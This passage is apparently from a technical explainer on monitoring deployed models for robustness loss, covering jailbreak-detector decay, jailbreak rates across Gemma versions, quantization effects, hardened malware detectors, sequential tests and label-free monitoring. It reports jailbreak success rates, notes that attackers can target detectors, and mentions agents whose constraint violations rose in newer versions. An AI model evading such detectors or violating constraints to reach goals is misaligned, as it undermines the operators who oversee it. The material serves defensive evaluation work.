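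Results on the papers were much more stable. Most models, whatever their design, lost about 3 points when sorting later papers into seven subjects. That figure probably understates the loss, because all the text models were built on existing language models that had already learned from recent text. A model "trained up to 2005" therefore had indirect access to vocabulary from later years, which a model actually deployed in 2005 would not have had.

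### Ten months of jailbreaks

Unlike changes in hairstyles, changes in attacks can be a response to the classifier, because attackers have a reason to abandon whatever stops working. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a detector, a separate model that checks prompts for jailbreaks before they reach a language model. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's prompts.

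Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks that this detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The whole system can become less robust even if the language model behind the detector stays the same. For example, if half of all undetected jailbreaks succeeded, the system's attack success rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.8%.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. People labelled only the first month's prompts. After that, the detector trained on its own labels for each week's prompts, which worked as well as training on correct labels.

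This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones before it learned from them. With a month of labelled data at the start, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the last month's results. With only a week of labelled data, monthly retraining barely helped, raising the share of jailbreaks caught from 95.5% to 95.6% at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

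The retrained detector handled sudden changes poorly. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. A second method, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets harmful answers to other requests, caught 51% and 79%. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag new attacks for human analysts.

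The speed of this decay is specific to the data. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing repeatedly from 76 templates according to their popularity on a website. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The experiment therefore reflects changes in which jailbreaks are popular, and an attacker who targeted the detector could make it outdated much sooner.

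### New versions and lower precision

The system itself can also change. An operator may replace a model with its successor, train it further on new data or switch to a version that is cheaper to run, and the provider of an online model may update it without notice. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with an automated search for jailbreaks. The average attack success rates, from the first generation to the fourth, were 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%, so the third generation was easier to jailbreak than the second.

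Mitra ran the search with only three random seeds per model. Every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than every run on Gemma 2, but six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those, every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, and Mitra claims no statistical significance. An earlier version of the paper reported p-values near 0.03 because of a programming error.

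One run with 400 harmful prompts and no search gives some further evidence that the difference is real. The rate was 5.2% for Gemma 2 and 11.3% for Gemma 3. If the prompts are treated as independent, the gap is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Errors by the judge might explain it, because when a larger model checked 46 responses that the judge had labelled harmful, it agreed on only 34.

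Mitra also replayed the attacks from each generation on the others. Attacks from other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. An operator who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and repeated only the old attacks would have seen the attack success rate fall from 19.0% to below 7%, but the rate in a new search was 33.7%. After an update, testers therefore need to search for new attacks as well as repeat the old ones.

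A model can change even when nobody trains it. To save memory, operators often use quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Rounding the numbers changes some of the model's answers, and the effect on safety differs between models. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a 4-bit version of the small model Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests less often than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Two Qwen models complied slightly more often after quantization on one set of harmful requests.

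Earlier results on quantization also disagree. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews them and cites a 2024 study by Belkhiter and colleagues. In that study, quantized models were better at resisting attacks copied from other models but more vulnerable to direct attacks, so a single robustness score could hide both changes.

Compressing a model can severely damage its robustness. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reduced the precision of the temporary memory that models use while generating text. Refusal behaviour collapsed at 6 bits in one Qwen model, at 4 bits in Mistral-7B, and only at 2 bits in the Llama and Gemma models. The Qwen model's score on an ordinary instruction-following test also fell at 6 bits, from 69.5% to 16.8%, so its operator could have noticed the problem without a safety test. A smaller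 loss of robustness might leave ordinary scores unchanged. A robustness result for the full-precision model is weak evidence about an untested compressed version.

### More accurate and less robust

Updates that improve accuracy can also reduce robustness, as McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *REPLICANT* with seven types of detector for malicious Android apps. Without updates, the detectors' average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 100) was 80.4 in the first month of use but 26.7 over three years. The two remedies they tried were monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps and hardening, which here means adversarial training on malware that an attack program has modified to avoid detection.

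The table shows averages over the three years. The attack success rate is for an attacker with full access to the original detector:

| Treatment of the detectors | F1 score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates with repeated hardening | 49.0 | 0.6% |

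For the hardened detectors, ordinary monthly updates raised the F1 score from 29.5 to 47.9 but also raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. An operator who tracked only F1 would have seen a large improvement. Adding modified malware to the monthly training data prevented nearly all the loss of robustness and kept accuracy almost as high as ordinary updates did.

Tracking only attack success would be just as misleading, so the operator needs to track the F1 score too. A detector that flagged every app would have an attack success rate of zero, but its F1 score would be 18, because about 10% of the apps in the study were malicious.

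The attackers in the table never changed, so the 0.6% result doesn't show that repeated hardening would hold off attackers who kept learning. In a separate experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the modifications available to the attacker. Attacks on the same detectors succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker used only that half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the modifications.

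### Do 91% of models degrade?

A widely quoted figure suggests that nearly every model needs monitoring because 91% degrade over time. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it on data from some time later, and compared the new error with the error at the start:

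$$E_{rel}=\frac{\text{mean squared error later}}{\text{mean squared error at training time}}.$$

A value of 1 means no change, and 2 means the mean squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues do not state how large or lasting an increase had to be for a pair to count as degraded. If any increase was enough, the 91% could include many changes too small to matter to a user.

The 128 pairs are also far from independent. Fifteen of the 32 datasets record flight delays at US airports and eleven record the prices of individual stocks, so 26 come from two industries. The others record the weather in Basel and waiting times at four hospital facilities. All the models predicted a number, and none classified images, wrote text or faced an attacker. The study measured ordinary prediction error, so it contains no evidence about how often robustness declines.

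Later papers sometimes extend the finding to other fields. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, cite it as evidence that most clinical AI models become much less effective within years, but the original study's only hospital data concerned delays before examinations. Other evidence supports their concern about clinical models, including changes in hospitals' diagnosis codes and the disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also explain that frequent retraining is often impractical in hospitals because experts have to label new cases and privacy rules restrict the use of records.

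In other respects, Vela and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the models. They used only models that predicted well at first, and they left out datasets with abrupt changes, which would probably have caused more failures. Their individual cases are more informative than the percentage. Some models' errors stayed almost the same for several years, even though the data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network predicted accurately for a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. An operator therefore can't tell from the data alone whether a model will stay accurate.

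### When little monitoring may be enough

Freezing a model removes only one cause of robustness drift. The bug detector trained on code from 2012 to 2014 and the jailbreak detector that missed more attacks each month were both frozen. A frozen model needs little monitoring only if its surroundings are also stable.

An image classifier might check bottle caps inside a closed machine, where the factory controls the camera, the lighting and the caps, and the definition of a good cap stays the same. Nobody gains by fooling the classifier, and nobody updates its software. If the original test used caps from this machine, there is little reason to expect the error rate to change much. The factory might only need to run reference caps through the machine occasionally and repeat the full test after replacing a lamp or changing suppliers.

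How often to check depends on how often something important changes and how much harm a fault does before someone notices. If harmful changes happen at random, on average $\lambda$ times a year, and the operator checks every $T$ years, a fault lasts about $T/2$ years before the next check. When faults are rare, the system is then faulty for a share of roughly

$$\lambda T/2$$

of the time, assuming that every check finds the fault and that repairs are immediate. With one harmful change every five years, annual checks leave the bottle-cap classifier faulty about 10% of the time, and monthly checks less than 1%. A factory that loses a few bottles might accept 10%, but a hospital could not.

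By the same calculation, a public chatbot needs more attention. If an important new kind of jailbreak appeared every two months, monthly checks would leave the system exposed to an undetected one about a quarter of the time. The operator also can't rely on the rate of new jailbreaks staying constant, because attackers can respond to each repair.

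## How can repeated tests catch a drop without constant false alarms?

An operator can detect a drop in robustness most directly by repeatedly testing the deployed model on inputs with known correct outcomes, such as labelled photographs taken in fog or harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse. The operator has to choose these inputs and decide how many extra failures justify an alarm.

### Fixed and fresh test suites

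A fixed suite contains the same test cases every time, so if the score changes by more than chance can explain, the cause must be in the system or in the judge. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen suite of important tasks and past failures whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it uses change. The wording of the answers may vary, but a new factual error or a weaker refusal counts as a regression.

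A fixed suite can't show how well the model handles new kinds of input. For that, the operator needs a fresh suite, which is a new sample of cases from current use or of current attacks. Its score also reflects changes in use, so a drop doesn't prove that the model has changed. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both kinds of suite and measuring how many outcomes on the fixed one differ:

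$$D=\Pr[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ of the system does with request $x$, such as answering or refusing. Suppose an update makes a chatbot refuse 20 of 500 harmful requests that it used to answer, but answer 20 others that it used to refuse. The attack success rate stays the same, but $D$ is 8% and the operator has 20 new failures to inspect.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors on the same scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell for five successors and rose for four. Sampling error could explain four of the changes, but not the increases for Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points).

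An operator who uses a model through a provider's online service may not know when to rerun the suite. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 such services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check and compares the answers with an earlier set. In trials, it detected a new model version or lower numerical precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports a method that uses prompts for which the model's most likely answers are nearly tied, and that costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. None of these methods shows whether the model has become less robust,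 but an alarm from one is a good reason to run the full suite.

Even frequent testing can miss faults that occur only some of the time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded its model Claude's responses in 2025. In a passage quoted in Simon Willison's post *Anthropic*, the company admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

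### Two models and two sets of data

If both the model and its use have changed, the operator can find the cause by testing the old and the new model on both old and new cases. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate rose from 5% in January to 12% in July, and its developers updated it in between:

| | January's cases | July's cases |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 5% | 9% |
| July's model | 5.5% | 12% |

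The change in use alone would have raised the failure rate by 4 points, and the update alone by only half a point. The remaining 2.5 points come from the combination, because the update caused most of its extra failures on the new kinds of request. An operator who reran only January's suite would have missed nearly all of the increase.

The update's effect is therefore half a point or 3 points, depending on which cases the operator uses. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) addresses the similar problem of dividing one model's loss of performance among several changes in its data. It uses Shapley values, which average each change's effect over every possible order of the changes. For the chatbot, this method would attribute 1.75 points to the update and 5.25 to the change in use.

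Sometimes a model's performance on old cases matters most. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), developers retrain one hospital's imaging model on data from another hospital's new scanners. The retrained model must not do worse on the first hospital's patients, however well it does on the new data.

The operator has to keep a working copy of the old model, which is often impossible with an online service. The combined effect is also hard to measure precisely. With 1,000 cases in each set, and ignoring any gain from pairing, its standard error would be about 1.7 points, so an estimate of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

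### Thirty looks and a control chart

Suppose the operator runs a separate test every day for 30 days and raises an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If the model never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 79\%.$$

If the operator instead runs each day's test on all the data collected so far, the probability is lower because the tests share data, but it is still above 25% for an ordinary two-sided test.

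Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the problem with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence limit that should be too high at most 10% of the time. This held when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as new data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once soon exceeded 10%. Bayesian methods can have the same problem. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that stopping a trial as soon as the probability of a benefit passes 97.5% can greatly increase the number of false alarms.

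Factories have dealt with this problem since the 1920s, when the engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart. The operator plots each day's failure rate and raises an alarm only if it is more than three standard errors from its usual value. With 50 tests a day and a usual failure rate of 5%, the upper limit is 14.2%, so an alarm requires at least 8 failures in one day. That many failures occur by chance about once every 310 days.

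The chart detects large changes quickly. If the failure rate jumps to 30%, there is a 99% chance of an alarm on the first day. But if it rises to 8%, the chance is only 4.4% a day, and detection takes 23 days on average. The chart is slow to detect small increases because it tests each day separately and doesn't combine the evidence from a week of slightly bad results.

### Multiplying the evidence

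A sequential test combines the evidence from all the results so far and keeps the false-alarm rate under control however often the operator checks the results. Suppose an operator tolerates a failure rate of 5% and wants to detect a rise to 8%. The operator starts with the number 1 and, after every test, multiplies it by the probability of the result at 8% divided by its probability at 5%. A failure multiplies the number by $0.08/0.05=1.6$, and a pass multiplies it by $0.92/0.95\approx0.968$. The operator raises an alarm if the number reaches 20.

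After 100 tests, the product is about 0.5 with 5 failures, 2.2 with 8, and 28 with 13, so 13 failures are enough for an alarm.

To see why 20 is a suitable threshold, consider a model that fails exactly 5% of the time. On average, each test multiplies the product by

$$0.05\times1.6+0.95\times0.968\approx1,$$

so its expected value stays at 1 however many tests the operator runs. If the failure rate is lower, the expected value falls. Let $q$ be the probability that the product ever reaches 20, and suppose the operator stops when it does. Those cases alone contribute at least $20q$ to the expected value. Since this can't exceed 1, $q$ is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole life of the monitor, so the operator can check after every test.

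The guarantee requires each test's chance of failure to be at most 5%, whatever the earlier results were. If the operator runs the same 50 prompts every day on a model that always answers them the same way, the second day provides no new evidence about other prompts. The operator should draw new cases at random from a large collection. For a small fixed suite, comparing each answer with the earlier one makes more sense.

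If the failure rate really is 8%, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of

$$0.08\ln1.6+0.92\ln0.968\approx0.0081$$

per test. It has to reach $\ln20\approx3.0$, which takes roughly 370 tests on average. The exact figure is slightly higher, because the product usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

A single planned test with the same 5% false-alarm rate needs about 383 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 50 cases a day, that takes 7.7 days, while the sequential test takes 7.4 days on average. But the sequential test has only about a 65% chance of raising the alarm within 383 cases, and one time in ten it takes more than about 16 days.

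In return, the sequential test can continue indefinitely and reacts sooner to larger changes. If the failure rate rises to 20%, the product reaches 20 on the first day, after about 45 tests, while the planned test still ends on the eighth day. An operator who repeated the planned test all year would run it 47 times and have about a 91% chance of at least one false alarm.

A test before release can also stop early when the results are good. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses a sequential test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, with one threshold for passing an AI agent and another for failing it. In the paper's example, an ordinary test needs about 109 trials to distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%. With the same error rates, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 54 trials for the sequential test, whichever rate is true. A deployment monitor can't save trials this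 way, because it has to keep testing after a good result.

### When the drop comes late

The figure of 370 tests assumes that the failure rate is already 8% when monitoring starts. If the rate is 5% for the first 20 days, the product typically falls to about 0.001. After the rate rises to 8%, the product takes about 25 days to reach 20, instead of 7.4. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in its tests, which take longer to detect a change the later it occurs.

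The CUSUM method (short for "cumulative sum") avoids this delay by having the operator reset the product to 1 before the next test whenever it falls below 1, so that past good results can't offset evidence of a new problem. The resets also give the product many more chances to reach the threshold, so a false alarm will happen eventually. The operator therefore controls the average time until a false alarm instead of the probability that one ever happens.

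By standard approximations, the CUSUM with a threshold of 100 and 50 tests a day gives a false alarm about every 320 days, nearly the same as the control chart. It detects a rise to 8% in about 9 days, compared with the chart's 23.

These figures assume independent tests and a usual failure rate of exactly 5%. *E-detectors* (2022) extends such methods to cases where the operator doesn't know the distribution of the data. For the CUSUM, the general guarantee is only that the average time to a false alarm is at least the threshold, here 100 tests, or two days. That is far below the 320 days calculated for the simple case, so an operator who relies on the guarantee alone must set a much higher threshold and accept slower detection.

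### Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor

The running product needs a fixed limit such as 5%, but an operator usually knows the model's original failure rate only from a test, which has its own sampling error. Podkopaev and Ramdas deal with this by comparing two confidence limits. They calculate an upper limit $U$ for the original failure rate, and a lower limit $L_t$ for the failure rate in use after $t$ cases. The monitor raises an alarm when

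$$L_t>U+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate.

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, like the one that lets a tester stop counting votes early in randomized smoothing. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary interval's guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. If $U$ has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and the sequence of lower limits has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

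Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the monitor on simulated data. With 1,000 cases from the original conditions, $U$ was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. The tolerance added 5 points, so the lower limit had to rise about 7.5 points above the measured rate to trigger an alarm. Confidence limits that adapt to how much the errors vary were tighter than those from a standard formula and detected harmful changes with fewer cases.

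They then trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on damaged ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. In 50 runs for each kind of damage, only shifting the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although people would see it as the mildest change. Blur and a zigzag line over the digit looked worse but did not consistently raise an alarm.

In another experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each picture and made an error when the set left out the correct one. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently raised the alarm. A monitor that reacted to any change in the pictures would also have raised alarms about harmless changes.

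When conditions keep changing, the monitor tracks the average failure rate since deployment, which can hide a recent rise. Suppose the limit, including the tolerance, is 10%, and a model fails 5% of the time for 100 days and then 20% of the time. Even if we knew the failure rates exactly, the average wouldn't exceed 10% until 50 days after the change.

Timans and colleagues monitor the current failure rate instead, with a general form of the running product:

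$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\big).$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated failure rate, and $\lambda_i$ controls how strongly each result counts. Setting $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\lambda_i=0.632$ gives multipliers of 1.6 for a failure and 0.968 for a pass. Timans and colleagues choose $\lambda_i$ from earlier results, so the operator doesn't have to guess how much the failure rate will rise.

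They tested the method on a detector of unfamiliar pictures, gradually mixing photographs of house numbers into photographs of animals and vehicles. An ordinary running average followed the true error rate well but raised many false alarms. The product kept false alarms under control and followed the true rate more closely than the other methods that guarantee such control. It also had the shortest delays of those methods on satellite images from five later years, when land use had changed since the model's training.

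*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor to models that keep adapting to new inputs during use. The extended monitor compares the adapting model's average error with the original model's, so either a change in the data or a faulty adaptation can trigger an alarm.

### Delay, cost and false alarms

For a running product designed to detect a particular rise, the average number of tests until an alarm is roughly

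$$N\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm, $p_0$ the tolerated failure rate and $p_1$ the new one. For a tolerated rate of 5% and 50 tests a day, the formula gives:

| New failure rate | Delay with a 5% chance of a false alarm | Delay with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60 days | 93 days |
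| 8% | 7.4 days | 11.4 days |
| 10% | 2.9 days | 4.5 days |

Raising the alarm threshold enough to make false alarms five times less likely increases the detection delay by only about half, but detecting a rise of 1 point instead of 3 takes about eight times as long.

More tests per day shorten the delay but cost more. If each test costs $c$, harmful changes happen on average $\lambda$ times a day, and each costs $h$ per day until someone notices it, the expected daily cost with $m$ tests is

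$$cm+\frac{\lambda hN}{m}.$$

The combined cost of testing and undetected harm is lowest at $m=\sqrt{\lambda hN/c}$ tests a day. With two harmful changes a year, a daily loss 500 times the price of a test, and $N=370$, the best number is about 32. Ten times as much harm would justify only about three times as many tests. If an operator knows the model is about to change, it is better to run several hundred tests before switching to the new version than to spread them over the following week.

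Finding the correct answers for new cases is often the part of monitoring that takes the most effort. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reduces this effort by using another model's provisional answers for most cases and a few human labels to correct that model's errors. The paper tests the monitor on a small language model that answered questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Even with a permitted false-alarm rate of 25%, the monitor didn't raise an alarm until about step 500. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which had the same permitted rate but used only the labelled questions, raised one at about step 530. The new monitor therefore shortened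 the delay by only about an eighth, from 250 steps to 220. Using a more accurate model, GPT-4.1, for the provisional answers brought the alarm forward to about step 450.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks how long a monitor has to wait if it can label only a small share of cases. At a constant rate of one label per 100 cases, collecting 370 labels takes 37,000 cases. A monitor that labels every case once the results look suspicious can be much faster, but it still has to receive the label that makes it suspicious. Cao proved that if the monitor chooses cases using only earlier labels, its worst-case delay is at least about

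$$\frac{\ln A}{D}+\frac1b,$$

apart from smaller terms, where $A$ sets how rare false alarms are, $D$ is the denominator in the formula for $N$, and $b$ is the share of cases it can label under normal conditions. With $b=1\%$, the second term adds 100 cases. A monitor that also watches the inputs can avoid this wait if a harmful change alters them, but then even a harmless change in the inputs can make it request nearly every label.

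### Failures too rare for a schedule

Suppose a chatbot's rate of catastrophic answers rises tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. At 50 tests a day, the operator would see such an answer about once every 200 days, and the formula gives an average detection delay of about 21,000 tests, or 14 months. Detecting the rise within a week would take about 3,000 tests a day. If the rate only doubled, to one in 50,000, detecting the change at 50 tests a day would take more than 40 years.

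Stopping tests early to save money makes this problem worse. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that ends an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. By default, the software applies a standard five times stricter when the estimated success rate is below 1%, to avoid missing rare successes. This makes stopping too soon less likely, but the budget still limits how rare a failure the evaluation can detect.

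For rare failures, operators can instead repeat the more efficient methods, such as multi-level splitting or importance sampling, after every update. They can also monitor a more common warning sign, such as how often the model starts to comply with a dangerous request before refusing. Monitoring the warning sign works only if its rate changes along with the rate of the serious failure, which operators have to check separately.

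### Test suites that wear out

A fixed test suite becomes less useful if its prompts leak into the training data. According to *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), static safety tests also become less useful as developers fix the failures that the prompts used to expose and attackers invent new methods.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) regenerates its prompts to keep up with newer models and laws. Across 14 recent models, safety scores (from 0 to 1) averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts than on the 2024 ones. *ArenaBencher* (2025) also revised existing tests automatically, and one small Llama model's attack success rate rose by 13.6% on the revised prompts.

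Neither result proves that models had adapted to the old prompts, because the new ones may be harder, as *ArenaBencher*'s were designed to be. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester can run both sets on an old model whose training ended before the old prompts became public. If the old model's safety score is 0.06 lower on the new prompts and a recent model's is 0.15 lower, greater difficulty may explain 0.06 of the recent model's drop, and the other 0.09 suggests that it had adapted to the old prompts. The comparison is imperfect, because new attacks may also work better against recent models for other reasons.

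Operators can slow this wear by keeping part of the suite secret from the people who train the model and by regularly replacing some of the cases. Each time they replace cases, they should run the old and new ones on the same version of the model. Otherwise, a harder set of cases would look like a drop in robustness and raise a false alarm.

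## What can be monitored when the right answers are unknown?

A bank that uses a model to approve loans learns only months or years later which borrowers fail to repay. A hospital may wait weeks for a laboratory to confirm a diagnosis, and nobody ever checks most of a chatbot's answers. Without the right answers, operators can still monitor the inputs, the model's confidence and, if another company runs the model, signs that the model has changed. Monitoring these can produce false alarms and can miss a loss of robustness.

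### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of applying such tests to images. A picture has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of the methods first reduce it to a few numbers. The best method used the output of an ordinary image classifier:

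1. The classifier labels a set of old images and a set of new ones, and the tester records the probability it gives to each of ten categories.
2. For each category, the tester calculates $Z=\max_z|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)|$, where $F(z)$ is the share of images to which the classifier gives that category a probability of at most $z$. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. The tester raises an alarm if any of the ten gaps is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which here means at the 0.5% level.

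Rabanser and colleagues simulated many kinds of change in two collections of small images. On average, the method detected a change 47% of the time with 100 new images, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000. It always detected strong rotations, shifts and zooms with 10,000 images, but it detected weak noise only 10% of the time. With 500 images, it detected 44% of changes that affected only a tenth of the images, compared with 82% of changes that affected every image.

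A detected change need not be harmful. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects seen from one side and gave it photographs of the same objects from the other side. A two-sample test clearly detected the difference, but the classifier was no less accurate. They also found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of the MNIST handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in ten billion. With enough data, a two-sample test can detect very small differences, so a statistically significant result is evidence that a difference exists but doesn't show how much damage it does.

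To find out whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training another classifier to tell old images from new ones. People then label the images that this classifier most confidently identifies as new, and the operator checks how often the deployed model gets them right. This requires few labels, but the selected images are the most unusual, so the model's accuracy on them may be well below its overall accuracy.

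Rabanser and colleagues don't present their method as a defence against a determined attacker. Many different images produce the same output probabilities, so an attacker could choose images that leave the distribution of those probabilities unchanged. The method detected attacked images in 77% of tests with 500 images, but at least a tenth of the images in each had been attacked. If only one user in 10,000 attacks a system, the distribution of its inputs hardly changes.

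### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Operators would rather know how much accuracy has fallen than how much the inputs have changed. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, but models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. They choose the confidence level $t$ for which

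$$\Pr_{\text{old}}(\text{confidence}<t)=\text{error rate on old data},$$

and estimate the error rate on new data as the share of new inputs with confidence below $t$. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 old photographs, and 100 photographs have a confidence below 70%. If 360 of 2,000 new photographs taken in fog fall below 70%, the estimated error rate in fog is 18%. The photographs below the threshold needn't be the ones the classifier gets wrong, as long as the two numbers stay about equal.

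The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. One of the other methods trains two copies of a model and uses the share of inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error rate.

| Type of new data | Average confidence | Disagreement between two models | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
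| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The last two rows come from a test in which each category contains several subtypes, such as different kinds of vehicle, and the model is trained on only some of them. The threshold was the most accurate method in every row, but an average error of 18 points is too large for an operator who tolerates a drop of 10. The operator also can't tell from unlabelled data alone whether the estimate is off by 1 point or 18. An attacker who makes the model confidently wrong can also raise the estimated accuracy.

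In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues estimate a model's error rate from the statistical distance between its training data and the data it receives in use. For a classifier of German traffic signs, they made batches with increasing shares of corrupted images, measured each batch's distance and error rate, and fitted a curve relating the two. An operator can then measure the distance of new data and read the expected error rate off the curve.

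Such a curve may not hold for changes unlike the ones used to fit it. Garg and colleagues tested a similar approach by fitting a line between a confidence-based measure and accuracy on familiar subtypes of animals. On new subtypes, the line reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 24.4 points to 13.3, but the simple threshold had an error of 10.2 without any fitting.

### Identical scans, different diagnoses

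Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data in every situation, even with unlimited data. Accuracy can be estimated only if an assumption about how the data has changed determines how likely each answer is to be right for each new input.

Suppose a model diagnoses a lung disease whenever a scan shows a shadow. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. Shadows appear on 90% of their scans and on 10% of healthy patients' scans. Later, the share of scans with a shadow rises from 18% to 50%. An epidemic could have caused this if half of the patients now have the disease and it looks the same as before. Or the hospital may now treat older patients, who have more shadows of every kind, while a shadow still means disease only half of the time.

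| Per 1,000 patients | Originally | Epidemic | Older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a shadow | 180 | 500 | 500 |
| Sick patients with a shadow | 90 | 450 | 250 |
| Sick patients without a shadow | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| Model's errors | 100 | 100 | 256 |

The model is still wrong 10% of the time in the epidemic, but about 26% of the time with the older patients. If the scan shows only the shadow, the scans, the diagnoses and the model's confidence are identical in both cases. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate of the error rate for both, so its estimate must be off by nearly 8 percentage points or more in at least one of them.

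An operator who knows which kind of change has happened can calculate the right figure from the old labelled data, as in the table. The epidemic is a label shift and the older patients are a covariate shift. Garg and colleagues give a more general example with two overlapping bell curves and show that the two assumptions lead to different error rates for every classifier. Laboratory tests on a few dozen patients with shadows would quickly show which change has happened, because the disease would cause 90% of the shadows in an epidemic and 50% among the older patients.

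### An alarm based on predicted errors

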